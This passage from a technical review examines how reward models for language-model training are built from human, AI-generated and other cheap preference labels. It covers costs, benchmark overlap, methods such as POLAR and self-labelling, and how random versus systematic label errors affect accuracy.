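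The rules also limit whose preferences the data represent. Annotators followed the description of what a good answer should contain rather than their own preferences. They prioritized objective, uncontroversial pairs and discarded those they couldn't judge. The team classified about three-quarters of the collection as objective. Such data suit benchmarks whose pairs have a clear winner, which Liu and colleagues suggest is one reason for their high scores.

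### The cost of the human work

Liu and colleagues report that fewer than 500,000 pairs went through full human verification, but their other figures suggest a much smaller number. Fewer than 20 annotators, including some of the authors, together produced 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week for about nine months, or roughly 80,000 to 120,000 labels in total.

By the lower estimate, the amount of human work was close to that of OpenAI's summarization project and far below that of Llama 2. Each label took between 10 seconds and 5 minutes and cost an estimated $0.10 to $0.70, so the total cost would be between $8,000 and $84,000. The authors who labelled pairs received no extra pay.

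Machine labelling may have cost more than that. A budgeting guide in the appendix assumes $0.01 per pair for stage 2, and at that price 39 million pairs would cost $390,000. The guide also suggests that a team with $50,000 could match the earlier 70-billion-parameter model, but its plan exceeds that budget. It spends $25,000 on 50,000 human labels and $25,000 on 500,000 LLM labels, which leaves nothing for the several million more pairs it lists.

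A team with a small budget could reasonably stop after stage 1. That stage used nearly all the human labels but less than 2.5% of the pairs, and after it the early model already outperformed all earlier open models.

### Overlap with the tests

A collection drawn from more than 40 public sources could easily contain benchmark questions. The team removed every pair whose prompt shared a run of 13 words with a benchmark prompt. It later searched both prompts and answers for shared runs as short as 5 words, using a language model to exclude common phrases. The team found no real overlap, but reworded test questions could still go undetected, as with the 2024 set.

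RewardBench 2 is a useful check because it came out too late to influence the early experiments and most of its prompts are new. The V2 model built on Llama 3.1 8B scores 84.1% on it, while the team's 2024 model, built on the same base model, scores 71.8%. Copied test questions are unlikely to explain this 12-point gain.

Accuracy on human votes rises even more, from 62.2% to 77.3% on the Chatbot Arena votes in PPE. In WorldPM, training on forum votes had not steadily improved accuracy on this kind of test. Some of the difference may come from training data from the same website, since Arena has published votes that anyone can train on. But a reward model that Liu and colleagues trained on 100,000 of those public votes alone reached only 69.4%.

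That model was one of 39 that the team trained by the same method, each on a single public dataset. The best dataset, a mixture from the Allen Institute for AI, gave an average of 69.4 over the seven tests. All the datasets combined gave 68.9, below the 70.2 of the 2024 model, which was trained on fewer than 80,000 selected pairs. A single source can be narrow. For example, training on the public Arena votes gave the best result of any dataset on PPE's human votes but an average of only 61.7 over the seven tests.

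The V2 models also did well as rewards for training policies. A policy built on Llama 3.1 8B averaged 33.2 on four chat benchmarks before reinforcement learning. Training against the V2 model raised the average to 40.9, while training against the 2024 reward model of the same size lowered it to 31.6. The team chose the training prompts from its own preference pool. This may have favored V2, which had learned from answers to similar prompts.

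### Results from other teams

Nobody outside the team appears to have repeated the full experiment. Readers asked on the paper's page at Hugging Face, a model-sharing site, whether Liu and colleagues would release the 40 million pairs, and the discussion shows no reply. Other researchers can test the published models but can't easily rerun the curation.

Tests of the models broadly support the reported scores. *Support Vector Rubrics* (2026) found that a Skywork reward model had the highest average, 90.3, on three general benchmarks. This is probably the V2 Llama model, since the two have identical safety scores on RewardBench 2. But it scored only 64.1% at judging whether an answer followed precise instructions, compared with 81.9% for a method that scores answers on learned written criteria. Curating public pairs may not help much with a skill that those pairs rarely test.

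An outside result also helps separate the effect of the data from that of the base model. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) trained Google's Gemma 2 9B on the 2024 Skywork set and got 66.9% on RM-Bench. The Skywork team trained the same base model on its new curated data and got 86.1%. Two teams did the training, but small differences in method can't explain a 19-point gap.

The closest test of the general claim comes from reward models that judge answers about images. In *DT2IT-MRM*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) added five public datasets to 470,000 pairs of their own, first uncurated and then curated. To curate the public data, they had several reward models vote on each pair and flipped the labels that the votes contradicted most strongly. A group of language models then relabelled the pairs that still conflicted with the researchers' own reward model. The last column gives accuracy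 over all 6,128 test samples.

| Training data | Pairs | VL-RewardBench | Multimodal RewardBench | MM-RLHF-RewardBench | All samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own pairs only | 470,000 | 79.1 | 79.3 | 84.7 | 79.4 |
| With uncurated public pairs | 942,000 | 77.9 | 74.2 | 92.9 | 75.5 |
| With curated public pairs | 929,000 | 83.5 | 79.3 | 89.4 | 80.5 |

Here, adding uncurated pairs lowered overall accuracy by almost 4 points. Most of the loss was on Multimodal RewardBench, which supplies three-quarters of the test samples. On MM-RLHF-RewardBench, the uncurated pairs gave the best result, probably because one of the added datasets comes from the same project as that benchmark. With curation, overall accuracy rose instead, but only by about 1 point for twice as many pairs.

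Zhang and colleagues used no new human labels in their curation, whereas the Skywork team found that people are essential. Zhang's team instead got reliable judgements from GPT-5.2, which was given the correct reference answer when it scored the answers in their starting set. The filter needs some trustworthy labels to start from, but for questions with known answers these don't have to come from annotators.

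Driss, Frick and colleagues (2026), in *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources*, also relied on a small trusted set but weighted pairs instead of keeping or dropping them. They trained a reward model, calculated how a slight change in each pair's weight would have changed the model's loss on the trusted set, adjusted the weights and trained again. The training data were about 156,000 Arena votes, and the trusted set was 6,796 reliable science, math and coding pairs. Weighting lowered the loss on new pairs like those in the trusted set from 0.663 to 0.557. A model that gives every pair a probability of 50% has a loss of 0.693, so the model had learned very little about these subjects from the unweighted votes.

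Weighting also beat selection in a direct comparison, with a loss of 0.578 against 0.619 for the best method that discarded pairs. The strictest selection tended to keep pairs in which people preferred the longer answer, which could teach the model to rely on length. These experiments mostly used a reward model with only 0.5 billion parameters, though the pair weights it produced also improved models of up to 7 billion.

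The same researchers combined 45,000 human votes with 110,000 pairs labelled by the language model Gemini 3 Flash. Without weights, the combined set was no better than the human votes alone, despite being more than three times as large. With weights, it gave a lower loss than either source alone.

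## The case for replacing human labels with cheaper signals

Machines did most of the curation for Skywork-Reward-V2, but people still produced roughly 100,000 labels to guide them. Some researchers think reward models can learn mainly from signals that need few or no human annotators. The most obvious reason to use such signals is price. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a human preference label cost about $1 or more in 2026, and sometimes over $10 per prompt, while a label from a leading language model cost less than 1 cent. Another reason is that people can't reliably judge answers on subjects where the models' knowledge exceeds their own.

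Since 2025, researchers have trained reward models on which model wrote an answer, on labels that a model gives its own data, on how web pages continue, and on how users react in conversations. The reward models learned something useful from each signal, but the best results still depended on human rankings and good reference answers.

### Learning which answers come from the same policy

*Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* introduced POLAR, short for policy discriminative learning. Its first stage teaches a reward model to tell whether two answers came from the same policy. The justification comes from how developers train policies. They reward good answers but penalize the policy for moving far from its starting point. For any reward r, the ideal result of this training is a policy π* that satisfies

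r(answer) = β × log(π*(answer) / π₀(answer)) + constant

Here π₀ is the starting policy, π* is the target policy, π(answer) is the probability that a policy gives a particular answer, and β sets the strength of the penalty. If π* gives an answer ten times as often as π₀ does, that answer's reward is 2.3β higher than the reward for an answer both give equally often. The reward therefore measures how typical an answer is of the target policy compared with the starting policy, so a model that can tell policies apart has learned much of what a reward model needs to learn.

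The first stage needs no annotators because the researchers know which model wrote each answer. Each training example contains a prompt, two answers from one model (A1 and A2) and one answer from another (B1). The reward model reads the prompt with two answers at a time and scores how well they match. It minimizes the Bradley-Terry loss:

loss = −log σ(r(A1, A2) − r(A1, B1))

This first stage teaches the model to recognize similarity rather than quality. The second stage adds human judgement through 150,000 examples. For each one, a single policy writes three answers to a prompt and people rank them. The best answer becomes the reference, and the reward model learns to score the second-best answer above the worst. POLAR still uses more than twice as many human judgements as OpenAI's summarization project.

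The researchers fitted a power law to the loss of five models with 50 million to 1 billion parameters:

L = 0.9 × N^(−0.0425)

N is the number of parameters. Doubling N multiplies the loss by 2^(−0.0425), or 0.971, a reduction of about 3%. Over the fitted range, in which N increases twentyfold, the loss falls from about 0.42 to 0.37. The law describes how well the models distinguish between policies, so it doesn't directly predict how well they will judge human preferences.

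The released models have 1.8 billion and 7 billion parameters. For each RMB question, the researchers gave the models the top-ranked answer as a reference and asked them to choose the better of the next two. On science and technology questions, the 7-billion-parameter model chose correctly 81.0% of the time and the 1.8-billion-parameter model 79.7%, while the best conventional reward model got 54.8%.

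That comparison favors POLAR, because the other models were not built to use a reference answer. The researchers tried each of them with and without the reference in its prompt and reported the better result, but a model can't be expected to make good use of a kind of input it wasn't trained on. A version of POLAR that skipped the first stage also did well on this test, so much of the lead probably comes from the reference answer.

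Training policies gives better evidence for the first stage. The table shows average scores on 20 benchmarks before and after training against each reward model.

| Policy | Before | WorldPM, 72B | POLAR, 1.8B | POLAR, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternLM3 8B | 56.5 | 60.5 | 62.6 | 63.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 47.4 | 49.6 | 52.7 | 56.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 55.0 | 58.8 | 60.4 | 60.9 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 64.5 | 67.2 | 68.6 | 70.5 |

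The two POLAR models judged preferences about equally well, but the larger one produced a better policy every time, by 0.6 to 3.6 points.

For the InternLM3 policy, the researchers measured how much each part of the method contributed. A conventional 7-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same human rankings raised the policy's average by 3.2 points. Reference answers added 1.0 point, and the first stage, which uses the cheap signal, added another 2.4, about a third of the total gain. In the same experiment with the 1.8-billion model, the cheap signal supplied about half the gain. Training the policy to imitate the reference answers gave no gain, so the references alone don't explain the improvement.

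POLAR's main practical limit is its need for a good reference answer to every training prompt. If people write these answers, much of the saving disappears. If a stronger language model writes them, the policy learns to resemble that model. Rewarding resemblance may also give too low a score to an answer that is better than the reference but very different from it.

### A model that labels its own pairs

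Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, removed human labels from the training data entirely. They assumed that a language model has already learned from its training text what people mean by a helpful answer. Their algorithm, Internal Coherence Maximization, has the model label a set of pairs and searches for the labels that fit together best. It maximizes

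score = α × Σ log P(label | all the other labels) − number of contradictions

The first term, weighted by the constant α, is high when the model can predict each label from the others, which suggests that all the labels follow one idea. The second term penalizes contradictions, such as labelling A better than B and also B better than A. Without the second term, the algorithm could score highly by giving every statement the same label, and it nearly always did so on preference data.

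The search starts with eight random labels. At each step the algorithm picks an example, gives it the label to which the model assigns the highest probability, and resolves any contradictions. It keeps the change if the score rises and sometimes even if the score falls, especially early on, so that a few bad labels at the start don't trap the search.

On Alpaca, a public set of comparisons, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model trained on its own labels agreed with the majority of four annotators 68.0% of the time. The same model reached 65.5% when trained on labels from single annotators and 65.2% when trained on GPT-4o's labels.

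Wen and colleagues then built reward models from Claude 3.5 Haiku and the stronger Claude 4 Sonnet. On RewardBench, training on 5,000 self-labelled pairs beat training on 512 human-labelled pairs by 15.2 points for Haiku and 6 points for Sonnet. Using about ten times as much self-labelled data is reasonable when human labels are scarce, but the comparison doesn't show that the model's labels are better than human ones. The reported averages imply that on the same 512 pairs, self-labelling would lead by about 9 points for Haiku and only 1 for Sonnet.

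For Haiku, self-labelling was still slightly better than training on 5,000 human labels, but for Sonnet it was worse. On two difficult parts of the benchmark, most of the reward models scored close to chance, while Sonnet trained on 5,000 human labels got 66% right. Sonnet, the stronger model, apparently learned distinctions from good human labels that it did not learn from its own.

The researchers also trained two chat assistants, one against a self-labelled reward model and one against a human-labelled one. A reward model based on Claude 4 Opus rated the assistants about equal on average. The assistant trained against the self-labelled reward model did better on chat and safety but worse on math and code.

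### Web pages and users' reactions

Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) used neither human nor AI labels in *Scaling Reward Modeling without Human Supervision*. They cut mathematical web text into passages of 1,536 tokens and split each into an opening and a continuation. The true continuation was the preferred answer, and the continuations of the other passages in the same training batch were the rejected ones, so each opening in a batch of 32 gave 31 pairs. Their 11 million tokens make about 7,000 passages, which give about 220,000 pairs.

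Accuracy on RewardBench 2 rose by up to 7.7 points on average and by up to 16.1 points on math. The gains depended heavily on where the researchers cut the text. When they cut only at the ends of sentences, the average gain was just 0.8 points. Fan and colleagues think cutting mid-sentence works better because more of the wrong continuations then come from the same web page, which makes them harder to reject.

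These gains start from a very low base. Fan and colleagues compare each trained model with the same model before training, when its output layer still had random weights. At that point, the Llama models scored close to the 25% expected from guessing. The 3-billion-parameter model that gained 7.7 points ended at 36.2%. Their best model, built on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen chat model, reached 57.0%, compared with 84.1% for the 8-billion-parameter Skywork-Reward-V2 model.

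Most of the improvement in one of the policy experiments also came from the untrained starting model. Training a small Llama policy against the Qwen-based reward model raised the policy's accuracy on a set of math problems from 26.8% to 42.0%. Using the same reward model before its training on web text raised accuracy to 39.9%, so the web-text training added about 2 of the 15 points.

Users' reactions are closer to what a reward model is supposed to learn. *WILDREWARD* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) used WildChat, a public collection of conversations between people and language models. A language model read each user's next message and judged how satisfied the user was with the previous answer. In a sample of 10,000 messages, about 82% expressed no opinion, 17% were negative and 1% were positive. Dropping the unclear cases left 186,000 answers rated from 1 (explicit rejection) to 4 (explicit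 satisfaction).

These ratings apply to single answers, so the team couldn't use the Bradley-Terry loss. Their reward model, WildReward, estimates the chance that a rating exceeds each level and adds up the results:

score = 1 + P(rating > 1) + P(rating > 2) + P(rating > 3)

If the three probabilities are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1, the score is 2.6. Unlike a Bradley-Terry score, a score of 2.6 means the same predicted satisfaction for any prompt.

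The 8-billion-parameter WildReward model scored 69.7% on the hardest comparisons in RM-Bench, where the wrong answer has the fancier style, while the best of eight older reward models scored 62.8%. But WildReward did worse than the leading older models on RewardBench (86.0% against 95.1%) and on the human votes in PPE (62.5% against 64.6%). The comparison leaves out Skywork-Reward-V2, which scores 77.3% on the PPE votes.

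Reward models trained on the same amount of data were consistently more accurate when the reactions came from ten times as many users. This gives user reactions an advantage over paid annotation, which usually relies on a small group.

But users' reactions can conflict with what a developer wants. People often complain when a model rightly refuses a dangerous request. Peng and colleagues found and corrected 572 labels with this problem, about 0.3% of the data. Correcting so few labels raised the 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy on requests that should be refused from 28.5% to 90.4%, but lowered its accuracy on harmless requests from 97.0% to 72.0%.

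### What labels cost

Published prices vary widely because they cover different kinds of work. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023) estimated the cost of comparing two summaries from the list prices of Google Cloud's annotation service and GPT-4. *Comparing Bad Apples to Good Oranges* (2024) reported actual spending of $720 for 2,000 comparisons by Amazon Mechanical Turk workers and $100 for about 50,000 by GPT-3.5. *HRLAIF* (2024) gave prices in yuan for three annotators per pair and for GPT-3.5. Fan and colleagues calculated the cost of labeling ten public datasets with GPT-4o. The only explicit price for expert labels comes from Claru's *Why Crowdsourced RLHF Fails for Code and Math Models*, and Claru is a seller that stands to gain from the comparison.

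| Basis of the price | Human label | AI label |
|---|---|---|
| List prices, 2023 | $0.67 | $0.06 |
| Actual spending, 2024 | $0.36 | $0.002 |
| Three annotators per pair, 2024 | ¥6.3 (about $0.90) | ¥0.01 (about $0.001) |
| GPT-4o, 2026 estimate | – | $0.001 to $0.004 |
| Textbook's general figure, 2026 | $1 or more | under $0.01 |
| Claru, crowd workers | $0.02 to $0.09 | – |
| Claru, experts | $50 to $120 | – |

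AI labels are now so cheap that generating the answers can cost more than labelling them. For about 850,000 pairs, Fan and colleagues estimated $3,700 for generation and $1,980 for labelling.

Methods that mix human and model labels fall between the two in cost. *Self-Evolved Reward Learning for LLMs* (2024) started with human labels for 15% of the data and let the reward model label the rest over several rounds. At $0.67 per human label, this came to about $0.10 per example.

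Companies still spend heavily on human data. Zhu and Kang's *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs* cites a Bloomberg report that the labelling company Scale AI earned about $870 million in 2024 and expected $2 billion in 2025. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, it is unknown how much of the preference data behind the latest models comes from people.

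### One budget spent three ways

Suppose a developer has $100,000 and a million pairs of answers that need labels. The developer could pay crowd workers, pay experts, or use AI labels with human checks. The comparison below rests on these assumptions:

- Crowd labels cost $0.36 each, one worker judges each pair, and 20% of the labels are wrong. In *Comparing Bad Apples to Good Oranges*, workers agreed with existing human labels about 70% of the time, which is what would happen if both sets were independently wrong on about 19% of pairs.
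- Expert labels cost $50 each, the bottom of Claru's range, and 5% are wrong. The error rate is a guess.
- AI labels cost $0.01 each, and 20% are wrong before any checks. GPT-3.5 agreed with the existing human labels about as often as the workers did.
- The developer spends $10,000 on AI labels for all the pairs and $90,000 on human checks at $1 each. The checks guide the AI labelling, as in Skywork-Reward-V2, and reduce the share of wrong labels to 14%, the rate implied by that project's own spot checks.
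- All errors are random. A label from a set with a share *e* of wrong labels is then worth (1 − 2e)² of a correct label, a common approximation.

| Option | Labels | Wrong labels | Worth in correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd workers | 278,000 | 56,000 | 100,000 |
| Experts | 2,000 | 100 | 1,600 |
| AI with human checks | 1,000,000 | 140,000 | 518,000 |

A set of AI labels with human checks trains a reward model about as well as a set of crowd labels five times as large. If each doubling of the data adds 1 to 2 points of accuracy, as in the early studies of human comparisons, AI labels with human checks would give roughly 2 to 5 points more accuracy than the same number of crowd labels.

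Crowd workers seem the better choice here as long as they can judge the answers. The two options are equal on questions so hard that the crowd is wrong 46% of the time, or 41% if experts cost $10 instead of $50. Error rates that high are plausible for advanced math or specialized code, where an amateur can do little more than guess.

Human checks also look like a poor investment under these assumptions. Unchecked AI labels would cost $10,000 and be worth 360,000 correct ones. Spending the other $90,000 on human checks would raise that to 518,000, which is about half a doubling and adds at most 1 point of accuracy. But this result depends on AI errors being random. In the Skywork experiments, LLM judges alone added only 0.1 points, far less than human annotators did.

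The calculation also ignores what the pairs are about, which can matter more than how many there are.

### When the labelling model's errors don't average out

A language model tends to make the same kinds of mistakes across all the pairs it labels, so adding more of its labels reinforces those mistakes. This probably happened with the uncurated Skywork pairs. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* warns that AI labels can have systematic, unintended effects like this. The errors may also be more common in some subjects than in others. *HRLAIF* found that GPT-3.5's labels were much less accurate on problem-solving than on open questions, and had to add a separate procedure for math and multiple-choice questions.

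Human labels have systematic errors too, so their advantage over cheaper signals is smaller than it may seem. *UltraFeedback* (2023) asked three people to compare 400 pairs, with ties allowed. GPT-4 agreed with individual annotators 59.7% of the time, about as often as they agreed with each other, and with their majority 68.6% of the time. Some of GPT-4's apparent errors were therefore cases where an individual annotator disagreed with the majority.

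Consistent errors may sometimes do less harm than random ones. Wen and colleagues randomly flipped some labels in a correct set until it was as accurate as the self-generated set. Llama models given the self-generated labels as examples did substantially better than those given the randomly flipped set. The researchers suspect this is because the self-generated labels fit the model's own understanding of the task. That fit can help only when the model's understanding is close to what the developer wants.

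A more basic problem is that a cheap signal may measure something other than preference. POLAR's first stage measures resemblance, web text measures continuity, and WorldPM's forum votes measure what forum readers value. Self-labelling finds whichever concept organizes the data most clearly for the model. Wen and colleagues showed this with pairs of poems in which the "better" poem was always the one that mentioned the sun. Their method did no better than guessing, because the model's concept of a good poem had nothing to do with the sun.

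Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, found the same weakness in more realistic tasks. They asked a Llama model whether political statements were factually correct. Nearly every method sorted the statements by political leaning instead. In another test, the model chose between two solutions to a math problem, and the prompt said a character agreed with one of them, chosen at random. Most methods lost more than 10 points of accuracy. Combining several predictors, or adding labelled examples of an easier task, helped only in some cases.

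Those experiments used an algorithm similar to the one from Wen and colleagues, which earlier work had found about as accurate and which needs less compute. They also used several methods that read the model's internal numbers. They didn't test Wen and colleagues' algorithm itself, so the results are strong evidence about the general approach but weaker evidence about that algorithm.

In reply, supporters of self-labelling can point to *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026), which proves that, when only some examples have labels, preferring coherent answers is the optimal way to choose among explanations that fit those labels. In effect, this means choosing the shortest description of the model's behavior. The proof helps explain why self-labelling works, but it doesn't answer Canavan and colleagues' objection, because sorting statements by political leaning is also coherent.

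A practical reply is to keep a small amount of human judgement and use it where it helps most. POLAR uses human rankings to turn a measure of similarity into a measure of quality, and WildReward's corrections changed how it handled refusals. Human labels can also show whether a cheap signal has gone wrong. If a reward model is right about 80% of the time, 500 trusted labels are enough to estimate its accuracy to within about 3.5 percentage points, at a cost of $500 if each label costs $1.

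This safeguard fails on tasks that people can't judge, because there are no trusted labels to test against. Canavan and colleagues warn that a method could then go wrong without anyone noticing until it caused serious harm. Wen and colleagues designed self-labelling for tasks of this kind.

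## What wrong labels cost and which pairs are worth keeping

Forum votes, AI labels and hurried crowd labels are cheap partly because more of them are wrong. Developers should buy more pairs if wrong labels do little harm, and spend the money on curation if they do a lot. The evidence shows that the harm depends on the kind of mistake. Random mistakes have the same effect as losing a predictable amount of data, which extra pairs can replace. But if the mistakes all favor the same kind of answer, the reward model learns that bias however many pairs it trains on.

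### Reversing 30% of the labels

Shen and colleagues measured the harm from wrong labels by swapping the preferred and rejected answers in a random share of the training pairs, then training reward models on the result. They used the four public datasets from their study of dataset size. They describe accuracy as unaffected until 30% to 40% of the labels are reversed. The table shows held-out accuracy with 30% reversed, as a percentage of the peak for the same model and dataset.

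| Base model | HH-RLHF | UltraFeedback | Chatbot Arena votes | SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 350 million parameters | 88.6 | 95.0 | 94.9 | 92.6 |
| 1 billion | 90.1 | 95.4 | 95.4 | 94.4 |
| 7 billion | 78.9 | 93.3 | 94.6 | 84.9 |
| 7 billion, chat version | 92.7 | 93.6 | 92.4 | 90.7 |

These percentages make the models look more robust than they are, because guessing gets half the pairs right. If peak accuracy is 70%, guessing achieves 71% of the peak. The worst result in the table would then be an accuracy of 55%, a loss of about three-quarters of the model's advantage over guessing. The best would be about 67%, a loss of one-sixth of that advantage.

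The models also became less confident as the share of reversed labels grew, with the probability they gave to the preferred answer on RewardBench moving towards 50%. With UltraFeedback, the average gap between predicted probabilities and actual outcomes shrank from 0.183 to 0.086. The smaller gap doesn't mean the models' judgement improved, since a model that gave every answer a 50% chance would have no gap.

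### Why random mistakes leave the order intact

Suppose people prefer answer A to answer B with probability q, and mistakes reverse each label with probability p. A label then names A with probability

(1 − p)q + p(1 − q) = p + (1 − 2p)q

If each label has a 30% chance of being flipped (p = 0.3), a true preference of 90% becomes 66% in the data, and one of 60% becomes 54%. Every preference moves towards 50%, which explains the loss of confidence. But as long as p is below one half, the preferred answer still gets most of the labels, so with enough data a reward model can still learn the right order.

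The cost is that it needs more data. If the true preference is only slightly above 50%, the noise multiplies its distance from 50% by (1 − 2p). The number of labels needed to detect a small difference grows with the inverse square of its size, so each label is worth (1 − 2p)² of a correct one. For a more one-sided pair, the noise wastes even more. The value of a label is then

(1 − 2p)² × q(1 − q) / (q′(1 − q′)), where q′ = p + (1 − 2p)q

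| Labels reversed | Value of a label on a close pair | Value when 90% prefer one answer |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.64 | 0.39 |
| 25% | 0.25 | 0.11 |
| 30% | 0.16 | 0.06 |
| 40% | 0.04 | 0.01 |

Shen and colleagues' results for SafeRLHF roughly fit the discount for close pairs. Reversing 30% of the labels should reduce accuracy as much as dividing the amount of data by 6.25, or halving it 2.6 times. Each doubling of the SafeRLHF data had added 2.4% to 4.7% to accuracy, so the expected loss is about 6% to 12%. The measured losses were 6% to 15%.

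The discount also suggests that developers should label new pairs rather than label the same pair several times. If 17% of single labels are wrong, each is worth 0.44 of an error-free label. The majority of three such labels is wrong 8% of the time and worth 0.72, but it costs three times as much, so each label contributes only 0.24. This assumes that new pairs cost little to produce and that mistakes are random.

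A label that is usually wrong is useful once reversed. The discount is the same for p = 0.2 and p = 0.8, and only a label that is wrong half the time is worthless. In *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024), the 20% of pairs with the lowest estimated preference strength made the reward model worse, and reversing their labels made it better. The discount also helps explain why reversing labels in Skywork-Reward-V2 depended on a good filter. A reversed label is worth about 0.71 times as much as a correct label if the filter is right 92% of the time, but only 0.04 times as much if it is right 60% of the time.

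### How much of the gain from curation is noise removal

Suppose curation reduces the share of wrong labels from 25% to 10%. On close pairs, the value of each label rises from 0.25 to 0.64, which has the same effect as 2.56 times as much data. If each doubling of the data adds about one point of accuracy, the gain is 1.4 points. For pairs where 90% of people prefer one answer, the gain is 1.9 points.

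Changing the sources of the 2024 Skywork-Reward data raised accuracy by 4 to 5 points. Removing random noise could explain a gain of 4.5 points only if nearly 40% of the old labels were wrong and all the new ones were right. Source, coverage and consistent bias probably mattered more than random noise. This is an inference from the discount for wrong labels and the usual gain per doubling of data, and none of the studies tested it directly.

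Noise may explain more of the gain in Skywork-Reward-V2, whose public labels were much worse. The team's spot checks suggest that curation reduced the share of wrong labels from about 41% to 14%. That would make each curated label as useful as 16 uncurated ones, which would account for about 4 of the 7 points by which the curated model led the uncurated one after eight rounds.

The discount can also exaggerate the harm from ordinary disagreement. If people split 55 to 45 on a pair, 45% of correctly recorded labels will name the less popular answer. Those labels are not mistakes, and the Bradley-Terry model accounts for them. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) notes that real disagreement occurs mostly on complex or ambiguous prompts, whereas Shen and colleagues reversed labels on easy and hard pairs alike.

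Aouad and colleagues tested this natural kind of disagreement by drawing labels from the Bradley-Terry model instead of always preferring the higher-scoring answer. This changed 33.6% of their 300,000 labels. The improvement still followed the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, though less closely. Their theory predicts the same pattern with noisy labels, but only once there are more comparisons.

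Programming problems also allow a comparison of label errors with data sources, because tests can check the answers. *CodeScaler* (Zhu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) trained one reward model on pairs whose preferred program had passed every test, and another on pairs whose preferred program only had to pass more than 70% of them. The looser rule lowered the resulting policy's average score across four benchmarks from 38.6 to 37.9, with lower scores on two and higher scores on the other two.

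Changing the source of the problems had a larger effect. When the researchers replaced contest problems that had verified tests with problems that had automatically generated tests, scores fell by 0.7, 2.6 and 4.4 points on the three reported benchmarks. The problems changed along with the tests, so labels alone may not explain the drop.

### Why a taste for length does not average out

The calculation changes when mistakes depend on what the answers look like. *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* (2026) gives a formula with two error rates, which can describe labelers who favor long answers. Let q be the true probability that people prefer the longer answer. The labels name the longer answer with probability

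(1 − ε₀)q + ε₁(1 − q)

Here ε₀ is the error rate when the longer answer is really preferred, and ε₁ is the error rate when the shorter one is. If ε₀ is 10%, ε₁ is 30% and 40% of people prefer the longer answer, 54% of the labels would favor it, which reverses the true order. If both error rates were 20%, only 44% of the labels would favor the longer answer, and the shorter one would still win. With more labels, the reward model would more reliably learn the wrong order in the first case and the right order in the second.

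Driss and colleagues proved a similar result for linear regression. In their example, half the training labels are correct and the others contain an error of size δ whose direction depends on an irrelevant feature. As the data grow, the model's weight for that feature approaches about 0.4δ, when the correct weight is zero. Fine-tuning on a small set of correct examples doesn't fully remove the error, but choosing the training examples that give the best results on that set does in the limit.

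Even a few biased pairs can affect a reward model. In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) started with 71,600 UltraFeedback pairs and removed those that contained lists or bold text. They then added pairs in which the preferred answer had the formatting and the rejected answer was the same text without it. They tested each reward model on 200 pairs of answers that differed only in formatting, so an unbiased model should choose the formatted answer about half the time.

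| Biased pairs added, as a share of the data | Prefers the list | Prefers bold text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51.0% | 57.5% |
| 0.14% | 71.5% | 61.0% |
| 0.35% | 74.0% | 66.0% |
| 0.70% | 77.5% | 88.0% |

About 100 pairs were enough to give the model a strong bias toward lists. Randomly reversing the same number of labels would reduce the value of the data by less than 1%. The experiment shows the effect at its strongest, though, because the original data had no lists left, so none of its pairs counteracted the added ones. In ordinary data, some answers with lists are rejected, which should weaken the effect.

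The same study found that all four of the preference datasets it examined favor longer answers. In the Chatbot Arena votes, preferred answers averaged 192 words and rejected ones 160. Biases also pass from one model to another through labels. ArmoRM, which supplied about 73% of the labels in the 2024 Skywork set, chose the answer with bold text in 98% of pairs where the two answers were otherwise identical.

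A preference for longer answers is sometimes correct. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) points out that people often value detail, which takes more words, and sometimes ask for it. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) describes an experiment in which balancing the training data by length lowered overall accuracy and more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where annotators favored the longer answer. Curation aimed at one bias can also strengthen another. After training on OffsetBias, which targets several biases, a reward model chose bold text less often (77.5% instead of 95.5%) but lists more often (84% instead of 68.5%).

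Agreement between labelers can't reveal a bias they share. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that stressful working conditions could push many raters' choices in the same direction. Independent changes in mood around a stable preference would average out, but a lasting shift would not, even if the raters worked separately. They present this as a hypothesis and have no data on it yet.

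Some consistent labeling errors do little harm. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compared random and systematic noise in the HelpSteer2 labels, which record how strongly people preferred one answer to another. RewardBench accuracy was 84.3% with the original labels, 80.4% with 25% random noise and 75.7% with 50%. With a systematic shift, it stayed between 80.8% and 84.6%. The shift represented poor calibration rather than a preference for a certain kind of answer. It may do little harm because it gives the reward model no irrelevant feature to learn.

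### Giving each pair its own weight

Counting every label equally wastes data when some labels are more reliable than others. Driss and colleagues found that Gemini 3 Flash agreed with Chatbot Arena users on 68% of the pairs both had judged. This rate could explain why adding 110,000 Gemini labels to 45,000 human votes didn't help until they weighted the pairs.

The test measures agreement with human votes, so each of Gemini's disagreements counts as an error. If those errors are random, p is 0.32 and a Gemini label carries 1 − 2p = 0.36 of the signal in a human vote. The value of the combined set, in human votes, is

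equal weights: (45,000 + 0.36 × 110,000)² / 155,000 ≈ 46,000

best weights: 45,000 + 0.36² × 110,000 ≈ 59,000

With equal weights, the noise in the Gemini labels cancels nearly all of their benefit. In general, adding a small batch of noisier labels at equal weight helps only if each new label carries more than half as much signal as an existing one.

Weighting also brought the Gemini labels alone much closer to the human votes. Random errors can't explain this, because weighting couldn't have had that effect if every Gemini label were equally reliable and every pair equally relevant. The method must have found pairs that were more useful for predicting the target votes.

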